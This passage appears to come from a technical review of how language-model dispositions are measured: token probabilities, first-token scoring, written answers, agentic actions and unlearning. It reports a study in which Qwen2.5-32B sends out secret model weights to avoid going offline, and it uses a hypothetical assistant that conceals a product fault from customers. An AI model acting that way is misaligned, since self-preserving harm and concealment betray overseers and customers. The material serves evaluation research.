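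|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | 2 | 57.4 | 97 | 18.4 |
| GPT-3 curie (base) | 2 | 52.4 | 99 | 19.6 |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 5 | 63.5 | 98 | 48.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta (instruction-tuned) | 6 | 65.3 | 98 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 14 | 71.4 | 100 | 79.4 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL (instruction-tuned) | 10 | 69.0 | 100 | 86.8 |

OPT 30B did best when nearly all of its probability was on strings outside the list of answers, and did no better than guessing when nearly all of it was on the list. Only the last two models improved, and FLAN-T5 had been trained on questions from CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta changed little, while text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 47.5 to 65.3 percent.

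Picking a letter is a different task from producing an answer, so a model may fail at it for reasons unrelated to wording. Wiegreffe and colleagues partly addressed this with their middle format, which listed the answers but still scored the full text. OPT 30B reached 35.4 percent in that format, against 57.4 percent without the list, so showing the options evidently lowered its accuracy. In a further experiment on MMLU, the models used the list to identify the eligible strings and mostly used the question to identify the right one. Showing the options without the question raised their total probability from zero to 67 percent on average, while changing accuracy by only about six points. Adding the question raised the total by another 3 points and accuracy by 12.

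Models do divide probability among wordings, as the original hypothesis held, and no later result has cast doubt on that. The evidence is much weaker for its claim that this division causes poor scores on multiple-choice tests. That explanation remains possible for questions without a list of answers, where the leftover probability is huge and the correction nearly always helped. It can't explain many errors where the listed answers receive almost all the probability, and the correction lowered accuracy there, with text-davinci-003 dropping from 65.3 to 52.9 percent on MMLU. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise giving base models the question alone and correcting the scores, and giving instruction-tuned models lettered answers without correction.

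A researcher who reports a model's preference between two fixed replies can also report their total probability without running the model again. That total bounds how much the unlisted replies could change the measured disposition.

### The case for reading probabilities directly

Many linguists regard string probability as the best evidence available about what a model has learned. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the fullest argument for this view. A language model computes next-token probabilities every time it is used, so these probabilities directly reflect what it has learned about language. Answering a question about language also requires the model to interpret the question and report on knowledge that may be only implicit.

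To test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement, a researcher can supply "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The researcher can also quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways, but nothing in its training guarantees that it will.

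Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with prompted answers in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judging the grammar of a single sentence, and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. Direct probabilities did at least as well as each of the three styles of prompt, except in a few cases in the word tasks. The more a task and its prompt differed from plain next-word prediction, the less the prompted answers agreed with the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted grammar test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

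The researchers acknowledge that they gave the models no solved examples, which might have improved the prompting results, and that they left out chat models because OpenAI did not provide the token probabilities. They still consider prompting useful for open-ended answers.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, extended the comparison to newer models and to world knowledge. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT) on pairs of sentences that differ in plausibility. When the reversed sentence described an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", log-probability favored the plausible sentence in 93 to 97 percent of pairs. When the reversed event was only unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, log-probability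 was right in 71 to 82 percent of pairs, compared with 95 percent for people.

Prompting gave inconsistent results. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all four prompts. The instruction-tuned Mistral scored 84 percent on the nanny pairs with one prompt, compared with 73 percent from log-probabilities, but only 50 percent, or chance, with another. Kauf and colleagues therefore argue that log-probability is more dependable. The right prompt may beat it, but that prompt differs from model to model, and a researcher has to know which one to use.

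They also found that instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of Mistral's log-probabilities on the nanny pairs from 82 percent to 73 percent, with most of the loss in active rather than passive sentences. This is a fairly pure example of training that changes string probabilities for reasons unrelated to the meaning the researcher wants to measure.

This argument may not fully carry over to dispositions. Hu and Levy use the linguistic distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. They suggest that a model's string probabilities correspond to its competence and its responses to prompts to its performance. Grammarians care about competence and treat performance as a nuisance, but someone who wants to know whether a sales assistant will mention the leak needs to measure performance, because the customer sees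 the assistant's responses.

The experiments also compare string probability with only one alternative, asking a model for its judgment. They are a good reason to distrust a questionnaire that asks the assistant whether it would disclose a fault, but they don't test the method of putting the customer's question to the assistant many times and reading the replies. They therefore don't show that log-probability beats behavioral testing in general.

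### Comparing strings that differ in one respect

Nearly all the successes of string probability in linguistics come from matched pairs, two sentences as alike as possible except for the feature under study. Hu and colleagues tested how much these successes depend on the matching, using 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. The models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. The researchers then pooled the English sentences, ignoring the pairs, and tested whether probability could still be used to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

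String log-probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. The measure was the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75 for either GPT-2 or the far larger Llama-3-70B. Averaging over length and adjusting for word frequency both helped a little.

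Critics had taken this sort of overlap as proof that language models don't distinguish probable sentences from grammatical ones. If models did, the critics argued, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that overlap is expected when the sentences also differ in message. They also measured how close in meaning the two sentences of each pair were. The correlation between the two log-probabilities generally weakened as the meanings diverged, as it should if the correlation comes from a shared message.

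The rule for designing a measurement is to compare strings that differ only in the meaning of interest. For two replies $s_1$ and $s_2$, which belong to the behavior classes $B_1$ and $B_2$,

$$\log\frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_2)}=\log\frac{P(B_1)}{P(B_2)}+\log\frac{P(s_1\mid B_1)}{P(s_2\mid B_2)}$$

The last term vanishes when the two wording shares are equal, so the difference in log-probability gives the relative frequency of the two behaviors. If the shares are unequal but their ratio stays constant during training, the difference still correctly tracks changes in relative frequency.

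For the sales assistant, a good partner for "Yes, the lid leaks." is "No, the lid doesn't leak." because both are blunt, short and about the lid. "It's one of our most reliable kettles" would be a bad partner because it differs in tone, length and topic as well as in candor. Suppose the assistant gives the admission with probability 0.018 and the denial with probability 0.006 before retraining, and the warmer style makes both replies a hundred times rarer. The drop in the admission's probability alone would suggest that the assistant has become much less candid. But the ratio between the two replies is still three to one, which correctly suggests that only the style has changed.

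The method has a weakness that matters more for conduct than for grammar. A grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart have much the same alternatives, so a change in style affects the probabilities of both similarly. An assistant that hides a fault has options that an honest one lacks, such as praising the kettle, changing the subject or recommending a different model. If retraining teaches it to conceal the leak with praise instead of a denial, the denial might become a thousand times rarer while the admission becomes a hundred times rarer. The ratio of admission to denial would rise from three to thirty, and the assistant would look ten times more candid while hiding the leak as often as before. Using several pairs with different wordings would help reveal this, since a real change in candor should show up in most of them.

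Another way to match is to keep the string and change the situation, as in the flipped version of COPA and a second experiment by Kauf and colleagues. They scored sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" after two different introductions, one in which the girl has dressed up as a canary for Halloween and one that only calls a child cute. The introduction that fits the sentence, here the costume, made the key word ("beak") more probable in 90 to 99 percent of the items, depending on the model, but made the whole sentence more probable in only 76 to 84 percent.

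The difference comes from the words after "beak". Once that surprising word has appeared, the model adapts to it and assigns a fairly high probability to a yellow tail even without the costume, sometimes higher than with it. The rest of the sentence therefore cancels part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. It is better to score only the words on which the meanings differ, and to keep those words few and early in the sentence. For the kettle, this means returning to the keyword score, the probability of "leaks" after "Yes, the lid", which has the drawback that the supplied opening already gives most of the answer.

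The part of a fixed string's log-probability that comes from its wording can still change with the prompt, so these experiments need situations that call for the same style of reply.

### Wrong answers and larger models

Comparing two strings also requires forecasting two quantities. Schaeffer and colleagues studied how this affects predictions about larger models. Suppose the right answer to a question with four options has a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model is right. If one of them has the remaining 0.6, the model is wrong. Forecasting the probability of the right answer is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will choose it.

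They tracked how predictability fell at each step from log-probability to accuracy. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for the listed options weakened its link to training compute, and scoring the result as right or wrong weakened the link further. This order held in at least 82 percent of their comparisons across model families, tests and statistical measures.

Switching to the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the correct answer without reducing them to right or wrong, did not restore the link, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect depends on whether either option's probability was close to that of the right answer, which varies from question to question. Schaeffer and colleagues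 suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

The supplier with five versions of the assistant faces the same difficulty. To predict whether a sixth version will prefer the admission to the denial, the supplier must also fit a line for the denial. Errors in the two lines add up, which matters most when the two replies have similar probabilities.

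### Scoring practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests tend to score base models by log-probability and instruction-tuned models by their written answers. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in 141 language varieties by more than 350 contributors, uses both methods. Each question comes with two possible solutions, or four in the part that the contributors translated into many languages. For base models, the test uses the log-probability of each solution divided by its length in bytes. Instruction-tuned models write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens, which the test marks by string matching.

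*Global PIQA* recommends written answers for most uses because base models find it hard to complete the questions without solved examples. Its main results all use written answers, and they cover open-weight models as well as commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were run with reasoning switched on. Reasoning also makes it harder to score a fixed answer, because the model writes a long passage before answering and that passage differs from one run to the next. The probability of the answer directly after the question leaves out the effect of this reasoning. To include it, a researcher would have to sample many passages of reasoning and average the answer's probability over them, which gives up much of the saving in compute. Many commercial models no longer return log-probabilities, so researchers can't score fixed answers on them this way.

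Linguists still use string probability, mostly with base models whose weights they can download. Hu and colleagues used only base models for their 280,000 pairs. The evidence for the method is strongest in this setting, where the strings are short, the strings in each pair differ in one respect, and the researcher wants to know what a model has learned rather than what it will do.

String matching works for scoring *Global PIQA* because the model chooses from a few solutions, and a program can easily tell which one it chose. An assistant answering a customer's question about a kettle has no such list of replies to choose from.

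## Comparing answer-token probabilities with what models write and do

First-token scoring avoids competition between wordings, but only by having the model pick a letter instead of writing a reply. Several studies have measured how often the letter matches the model's written reply to the same question.

### First tokens and written answers in 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 questions from American opinion surveys to six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest log-probability at the start of the reply. To get the written answer, they let the model reply in full and used a classifier to identify which option it had chosen. The classifier, a Mistral model they had trained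 on hand-labeled replies, was 99 percent accurate, compared with 55 percent for simple string matching.

The first-token answer and the written answer differed on 66.2 percent of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smaller model refused about half the questions, and the larger fewer than one in ten. A refusal usually begins with a word such as "I", but the option letters still have some probability at that position, so first-token scoring records the most probable letter as the model's answer even when the model refuses.

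Much of the mismatch had nothing to do with refusals. Suppose the shop's prompt lists the candid reply as A and the concealing reply as B, and the assistant starts its answer with "Sure" 97 percent of the time. As the first token, "A" has a probability of 0.01 and "B" has 0.02. First-token scoring ignores "Sure" and divides 0.01 by 0.03, which gives 33 percent for candor. But the answers that start with "Sure" may all continue with "I would send reply A".

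Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for all but one of them. Showing them an example of the format was less successful. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the first-token method then picked "C" about 85 percent of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32 percent when the model was told to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token answers and the written answers shifted toward A and B.

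For every model except Mixtral, the written answers were also more consistent when the order of the options changed. Wang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if a model gives the same answer in all ten orders. With the least restrictive instruction, the smallest Llama 2 had an entropy of 1.19 for first-token answers and 0.41 for written ones. Some of this advantage probably comes from refusals, since a refusal is the same whatever the order of the options.

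The error matters most for extrapolation because it changes with model size. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. All figures are percentages.

| Llama 2 model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 14.6 points when measured from written answers and by 19.0 points when measured from first tokens. The first-token measure overstates the improvement by almost a third because larger models are more likely to start with the letter they mean. If the error had been the same at every model size, it would have canceled out when accuracies were compared. No single correction to the slope would fix the problem, because between the two smaller models the first-token measure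 understates the gain, at 5.3 points instead of 6.6.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reading a later token would help. Gemma 7B usually begins by repeating "Answer:", so the study read its letter from the third token instead of the first. This made the scores slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. Gemma's first-token and written answers differed on 56.8 percent of MMLU questions, and their accuracies were 30.2 and 50.8 percent. For Mistral 7B, the answers differed on 10.2 percent of questions, the accuracies were 53.2 and 53.6 percent, and the two methods were about equally sensitive to typos and reordered options. First-token scoring can therefore be a good substitute for reading replies, but researchers have to read some replies to find out whether it is.

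### Newer models

These models are long out of date, and later ones follow instructions better. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) found close agreement between the two measurements on a sample of 100 fables in *MORABLES*, a test in which models pick the moral of a fable. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71 percent by label probabilities and 70 percent by the letter it wrote, and GPT-4o scored 81.5 and 83 percent. But the models only had to write a letter, so both measurements came from the same position in the reply. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about answers that start with a sentence.

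*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The models were asked to predict how particular people had answered questions about politics, with the options given as full words or letters, in the original or reverse order. The table shows how well a model's answers agreed across these formats, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

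| Method | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token after a supplied "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Output restricted to valid options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Free-text answers became much more stable as model size increased, but first-token answers did not. In the smallest models, first-token answers were the more stable of the two. Comparing a small model with a large one would therefore show the measurements diverging with size, the reverse of what happened with Llama 2. Ahnert and colleagues wanted to match human survey responses, so their results don't show which method comes closest to what a model would say about its own views.

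*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites contrary evidence from a comparison of ten models on the World Values Survey. Every scoring method was volatile and biased toward certain options, but sequence perplexity was the most robust. Perplexity is a transformation of the average log-probability per token, so this result favors scoring the full text of each answer.

Bias toward particular labels has also persisted. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models have extreme tendencies to answer yes or to answer no, whatever the question. Calibration can often remove such a tendency, but it can't help when the model would write something other than one of the labels. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, measured the probability that the reply is a valid bare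 number. Across instruction-tuned models and prompts, that probability ranged from less than 0.0001 to nearly 1.

### When the options have almost no probability

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which first-token scoring looked normal but measured almost nothing. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked the model how many of 100 readers would answer correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3-4B answered both questions, writing "A" and then "50" on the next line. The scoring method used only the probabilities at the first position, where the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about $5\times10^{-12}$. Rescaling them to add up to 1 still produced an ordinary-looking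 forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating the readers' right answers from their wrong ones, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then supplied the start of the reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and scored the next token. The median probability of the five numbers rose above one half in all nine models they tested, and the Qwen3 score rose to 0.62. Supplying the opening corrected where the probability was measured, but the forecast values were still slightly less accurate than always predicting 50 percent.

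The results for four sizes of Qwen3 are a warning to anyone who fits curves to log-probabilities. Without the supplied opening, the median probability of the five numbers was about $3\times10^{-15}$ at 4 billion parameters, $8\times10^{-14}$ at 8 billion, $10^{-8}$ at 14 billion and 0.004 at 32 billion. This is an increase of more than a trillionfold, or 28 nats. But a number was never the most probable first token at any size, and each of the three smaller models wrote a forecast after its letter on at least 61 of 64 items. A curve fitted to the first token would suggest that larger models are vastly more willing to forecast, when even the smallest almost always did. (The 4-billion-parameter model comes from a different release, so this isn't a clean test of size, and Guo and colleagues claim no general trend.)

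The ratio of two very unlikely strings' probabilities can be informative even when neither probability is, as in matched-pair comparisons. Guo and colleagues also examined a confidence score in the software library lm-polygraph. To compute it, the library prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true and records the probability of "True". On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together typically had a probability below one in ten million, because the Qwen3 models were about to write an option label instead. The probability of "True" scored 0.47 at identifying correct answers, slightly worse than chance. Dividing it by the total for "True" and "False" raised the score to 0.86. Such ratios are not always informative, since the forecasts in the reading task were also ratios of this kind and were useless.

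Guo and colleagues therefore recommend checking the total probability of the answer options, reading what the model writes without restrictions, and comparing the score with the outcome it is meant to predict. Only that comparison shows whether a low total has made the score useless.

### The task changes along with the measurement

A model can answer a multiple-choice question differently from an open-ended one, even when the researcher reads the full text of both answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". They compared multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with open-ended ones, such as a blog post taking a clear stance for or against the proposition, and used ten phrasings of each prompt.

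GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it chose from a list of options but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Either the list makes agreement more likely or the open format makes it less likely, and under either explanation the format accounts for about a third of the verdicts. The comparison didn't use token probabilities, so better scoring of the answer letters could not have removed the difference.

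The models did not express a fixed set of opinions in open-ended writing either. Small changes in the prompt's wording produced contradictory open-ended answers on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to test models in the situations they want to study and to limit their claims to those situations.

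Forced choice also produces preferences where a model might express none. Without an instruction to pick an option, even the most compliant of ten models gave a valid answer to only about three quarters of the propositions, and four models gave no valid answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for 24 newer models. When asked to state a preference and allowed to answer that they had none or that it depends, they gave one of those answers in 48 to 100 percent of cases. Comparing the first-token probabilities of A and B would have produced a preference in every case.

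### From a letter to a harmful action

The dispositions that worry safety researchers involve actions, not just written opinions. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made the most detailed comparison of answer tokens with actions. They studied one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in situations where it could protect a goal only by doing harm. They created 252 of these conflicts by pairing each of 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, with each of 18 harms, from leaking a meeting schedule to canceling an emergency dispatch.

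In the simplest version, the prompt states the goal and the harmful action, and the model chooses between performing the action and refusing it. The researchers took the difference between the logits of the two answer letters, which equals the log-odds of choosing the harmful action, and averaged it over five phrasings and both orders of the options.

These scores, which came from the probabilities of single letters, reflected a fairly orderly trade-off between a goal's importance and a harm's severity, at least when the model was answering with a letter. In separate questions, the researchers had the model compare pairs of goals by how bad it would be to lose them, and pairs of harms by severity, and they fitted a scale to each set of answers. A weighted sum of importance and severity on these scales explained 56 percent of the variation in scores among conflicts left out of the fit.

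To connect the letter to an action, Jaipersaud and Creager used two stages. The model first chose a letter. They then kept that letter in the transcript and asked for a tool call, a structured command to outside software, with one tool that carried out the harm and one that declined it. Let $w$ be the probability that the model picks the harmful letter, $q_1$ the probability of a harmful action after that letter, and $q_0$ the probability of a harmful action after the refusal letter. Then

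$$P(\text{harmful action})=(1-w)\,q_0+w\,q_1=q_0+(q_1-q_0)\,w$$

The model would rarely pick one of the letters in many conflicts, so the researchers also wrote each letter into the transcript themselves. After the harmful letter, the model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses. After the refusal letter, it did so in 71 of 2,520. With adjustments for phrasing and order, the estimates were $q_1=0.981$ and $q_0=0.034$, which gives

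$$P(\text{harmful action})\approx 0.034+0.947\,w$$

In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending its company's secret model weights to an outsider. The harmful letter had an average probability of 0.84, so the formula predicts a harmful action in $0.034+0.947\times0.84\approx0.83$ of responses. In the 30 runs where the model picked its own letter, it picked the harmful one 24 times and its action always matched its letter, so the observed rate of harmful action was 0.80. Letting $q_0$ and $q_1$ vary between conflicts barely improved the predictions.

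### Why the letter and the action agree

The design may produce most of this strong agreement. A language model continues the text it is given, and here that text already contains a decision attributed to the model. In the second stage, the model is offered the same two options again and is allowed to reconsider, but an answer consistent with the earlier one is the more likely continuation.

The inserted letters provide evidence for this explanation, because the model's action usually followed the letter in the transcript even when that letter contradicted its usual choice. In 135 of the 252 conflicts, the model almost always took the harmful action when it picked its own letter. These conflicts account for 1,350 of the responses that followed an inserted refusal. Even if all 71 harmful actions were among those responses, the model would have declined in about 95 percent of them.

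If $q_0$ is near 0 and $q_1$ is near 1, the formula makes the rate of harmful action nearly equal to $w$, whatever $w$ is. The close fit is therefore evidence that the model acts consistently with a recorded choice, but not that it would have acted the same way if nobody had asked for a letter first. One could test that by giving the same short prompt and asking for the tool call directly, but none of the eight setups does this. A straight line was also easy to fit because another 62 conflicts had rates near 0, leaving only 55 in between.

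The result may still be useful for systems that write down a decision before acting. If the model reliably follows its stated decision, a researcher can study the probability of that decision instead of having the model act each time. But the researcher would need to measure that probability in the situation where the system makes the decision, and Jaipersaud and Creager's other experiments show how much the situation matters.

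### Changing the format of the response

They turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and asked for an answer letter, a sentence of free text or a tool call. They also placed the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model acted through a series of tool calls. A judge model classified each free-text reply, tool call and mailbox run as the specified harm, a refusal that accepted the loss of the goal, or neither, which included harmless alternatives and appeals to someone else.

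| Setting | Harm or refusal | Harmful share of those | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, one letter | 1 (by design) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Scenario, free text | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| Scenario, tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| Mailbox, messages open and harmful action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Mailbox, messages open | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

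The last column is the product of the two before it. The harmful rate was twice as high for the tool call as for the forced choice. Slightly fewer tool calls than free-text replies ended in either harm or refusal, but a much larger share of those that did were harmful.

The differences are larger in single conflicts than in the averages. In the conflict over the secret model weights, the harmful letter had a probability of 0.84 in the short prompt but below 0.001 for every phrasing in the fictional scenario. Yet the model chose to send the weights in all ten free-text replies and all ten tool calls. A researcher who relied on the letter's probability in the scenario would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe in that situation.

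The published prompts suggest that the format was not the only cause of the difference. In the forced-choice prompt, the action is to "transfer proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outside party". The free-text prompt lists the same facts without that label, and the model wrote that it would send a checkpoint bundle to an accreditation panel's evidence mailbox. The model may have refused the action when it was described as a violation but chosen it when it was described as paperwork. The free-text prompt also includes a reminder that the model may refuse or escalate, while the tool prompt offers this only as a status setting in one of five tools. The missing reminder may explain part of the gap between 0.478 and 0.738.

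Adding the scenario changed the forced choices in a fairly regular way. If $d$ is the log odds of choosing harm in the short prompt, the fitted log odds in the scenario were $-7.53+1.10\,d$. A conflict needed a $d$ of about 6.8, or a probability of 99.9 percent for the harmful letter in the short prompt, to reach even odds in the scenario. The short prompt therefore predicts the level of the scenario scores very poorly. It predicts their order better, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is good enough to choose which conflicts to examine first, although many would change places. But both sets of scores come from answer letters, so the correlation doesn't show that either set ranks the conflicts by how often the model does harm in free text or tool calls.

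### Making the model find the facts

The three mailbox settings used the same messages and tools, and each produced 1,880 runs. In the first, the prompt displayed all the messages, and a note identified the harmful action as the only way to protect the goal. Without the note, the model had to work this out itself, and the rate of harmful actions fell from 0.453 to 0.254. When the model also had to find and open the messages, the rate fell to 0.028.

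That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because 84 percent of the runs ended in neither harm nor refusal. In one of them, the model listed the inbox, opened a single irrelevant message and reported that no action was necessary. It never found out about the conflict, so it had no temptation to resist. Its behavior is no better evidence of its disposition than the silence of a sales assistant that never opened the kettle's data sheet. A more capable model that read all its mail might do harm far more often without being any more willing to do it.

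Among the runs that ended in harm or refusal, 17.6 percent were harmful, about six times the overall rate. This figure is also uncertain, because no run reached either outcome in 25 of the 94 conflicts, so it covers a different and smaller set of conflicts than the figures for the other settings. The harmful share might not fall for other goals and harms. One researcher labeled 30 mailbox runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 25 of the verdicts, but only three of the 30 runs were refusals.

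Answer-token probabilities can't detect this kind of failure, because the prompt gives the model every relevant fact along with the options. They are therefore better suited to measuring what a model would choose once it understands a conflict than to predicting how often a deployed agent will do harm. The sampled rate describes what happened in only one environment, and it doesn't separate the model's willingness from its ability to navigate that environment.

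### Consistent choices that don't affect effort

Forced choices may also be consistent yet have no influence on other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices not used in the fit.

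The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when prompted to, since a direct appeal for effort produced the preferred piece 76.8 percent of the time. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, and those pieces won 40.5 percent of the time.

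The experiment tests whether models work harder for outcomes they rank higher. A model could fail to do this and still act on its ranking in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' donation advice and patterns of refusal matched their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is much closer to the original choice between outcomes than writing a better essay is.

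## Unlearning experiments: the reference answer becomes unlikely but its content remains

Most of the comparisons so far apply two measurements to an unchanged model. But the shop's supplier has retrained its assistant and wants to know whether the fall in the string's log-probability means the assistant is less candid. Unlearning experiments deliberately create this situation. Researchers choose an answer that a model should forget (the reference answer), train the model to make that string less likely, and then check whether the model still conveys the same content in other words. Because they know which string they made less likely, they can easily see any difference between the string's probability and how often the model conveys its content.

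Many of these experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. GPT-4 invented the authors, so a model can answer correctly only by learning from the benchmark's training data or by guessing. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the answers and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. They can also fine-tune another copy on only the remaining answers. This retrained model shows how a model behaves when it has never seen the answers to be forgotten. Such a comparison is rarely available for a disposition.

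### Two ways to push an answer down

Ordinary training raises the log-probability of each training answer. Gradient ascent does the reverse. For a question $x$ and a reference answer $y$, it adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer and the average runs over all the answers to forget. A log-probability can fall forever, so this training has no natural stopping point. Nor does the push weaken as the answer becomes rare, because the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ is the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ divided by $\pi_\theta$ itself.

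Negative preference optimization, or NPO, compares the answer's probability with the probability $\pi_o$ that it had in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_o(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets and $\beta$ is a setting. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than at the start.

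In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both methods to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10 percent of TOFU. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always". A larger Llama model did the same when asked which city contains the Acropolis, a fact it was not meant to forget.

NPO left the model fluent. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in, the model replied after NPO, "She mainly writes in English." This still gives the fact requested, and the reference answer is "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." Yet TOFU's probability score for the reference answer dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between the model's reply and the reference dropped from 1.00 to 0.20. The probability score is averaged over the length of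 the answer, so for an answer of 20 tokens, the probability of the whole string fell by 56 nats, from about 0.67 to about $4\times10^{-25}$.

### Where the probability goes

Whatever probability the reference answer loses, other replies must gain, and the softmax function determines which ones. As a simplification, suppose the model applies softmax directly to whole replies, with a logit $z_v$ for each reply $v$. Then

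$$\frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf{1}[v=y]-P(v)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the reference answer and 0 for every other reply. Gradient ascent moves each logit in the opposite direction. With a step of size $\eta$, the logit of the reference answer falls by $\eta(1-P(y))$, while the logit of every other reply rises by $\eta P(v)$. The replies that were already likely therefore rise the most.

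Suppose the sales assistant has only four replies, and the supplier takes one step with $\eta=2$ against the first.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the lid leaks." (pushed down) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| "Some water escapes around the lid when you pour." | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| "No, it has no known problems." | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| "Not that I'm aware of." | 0.05 | 0.06 |

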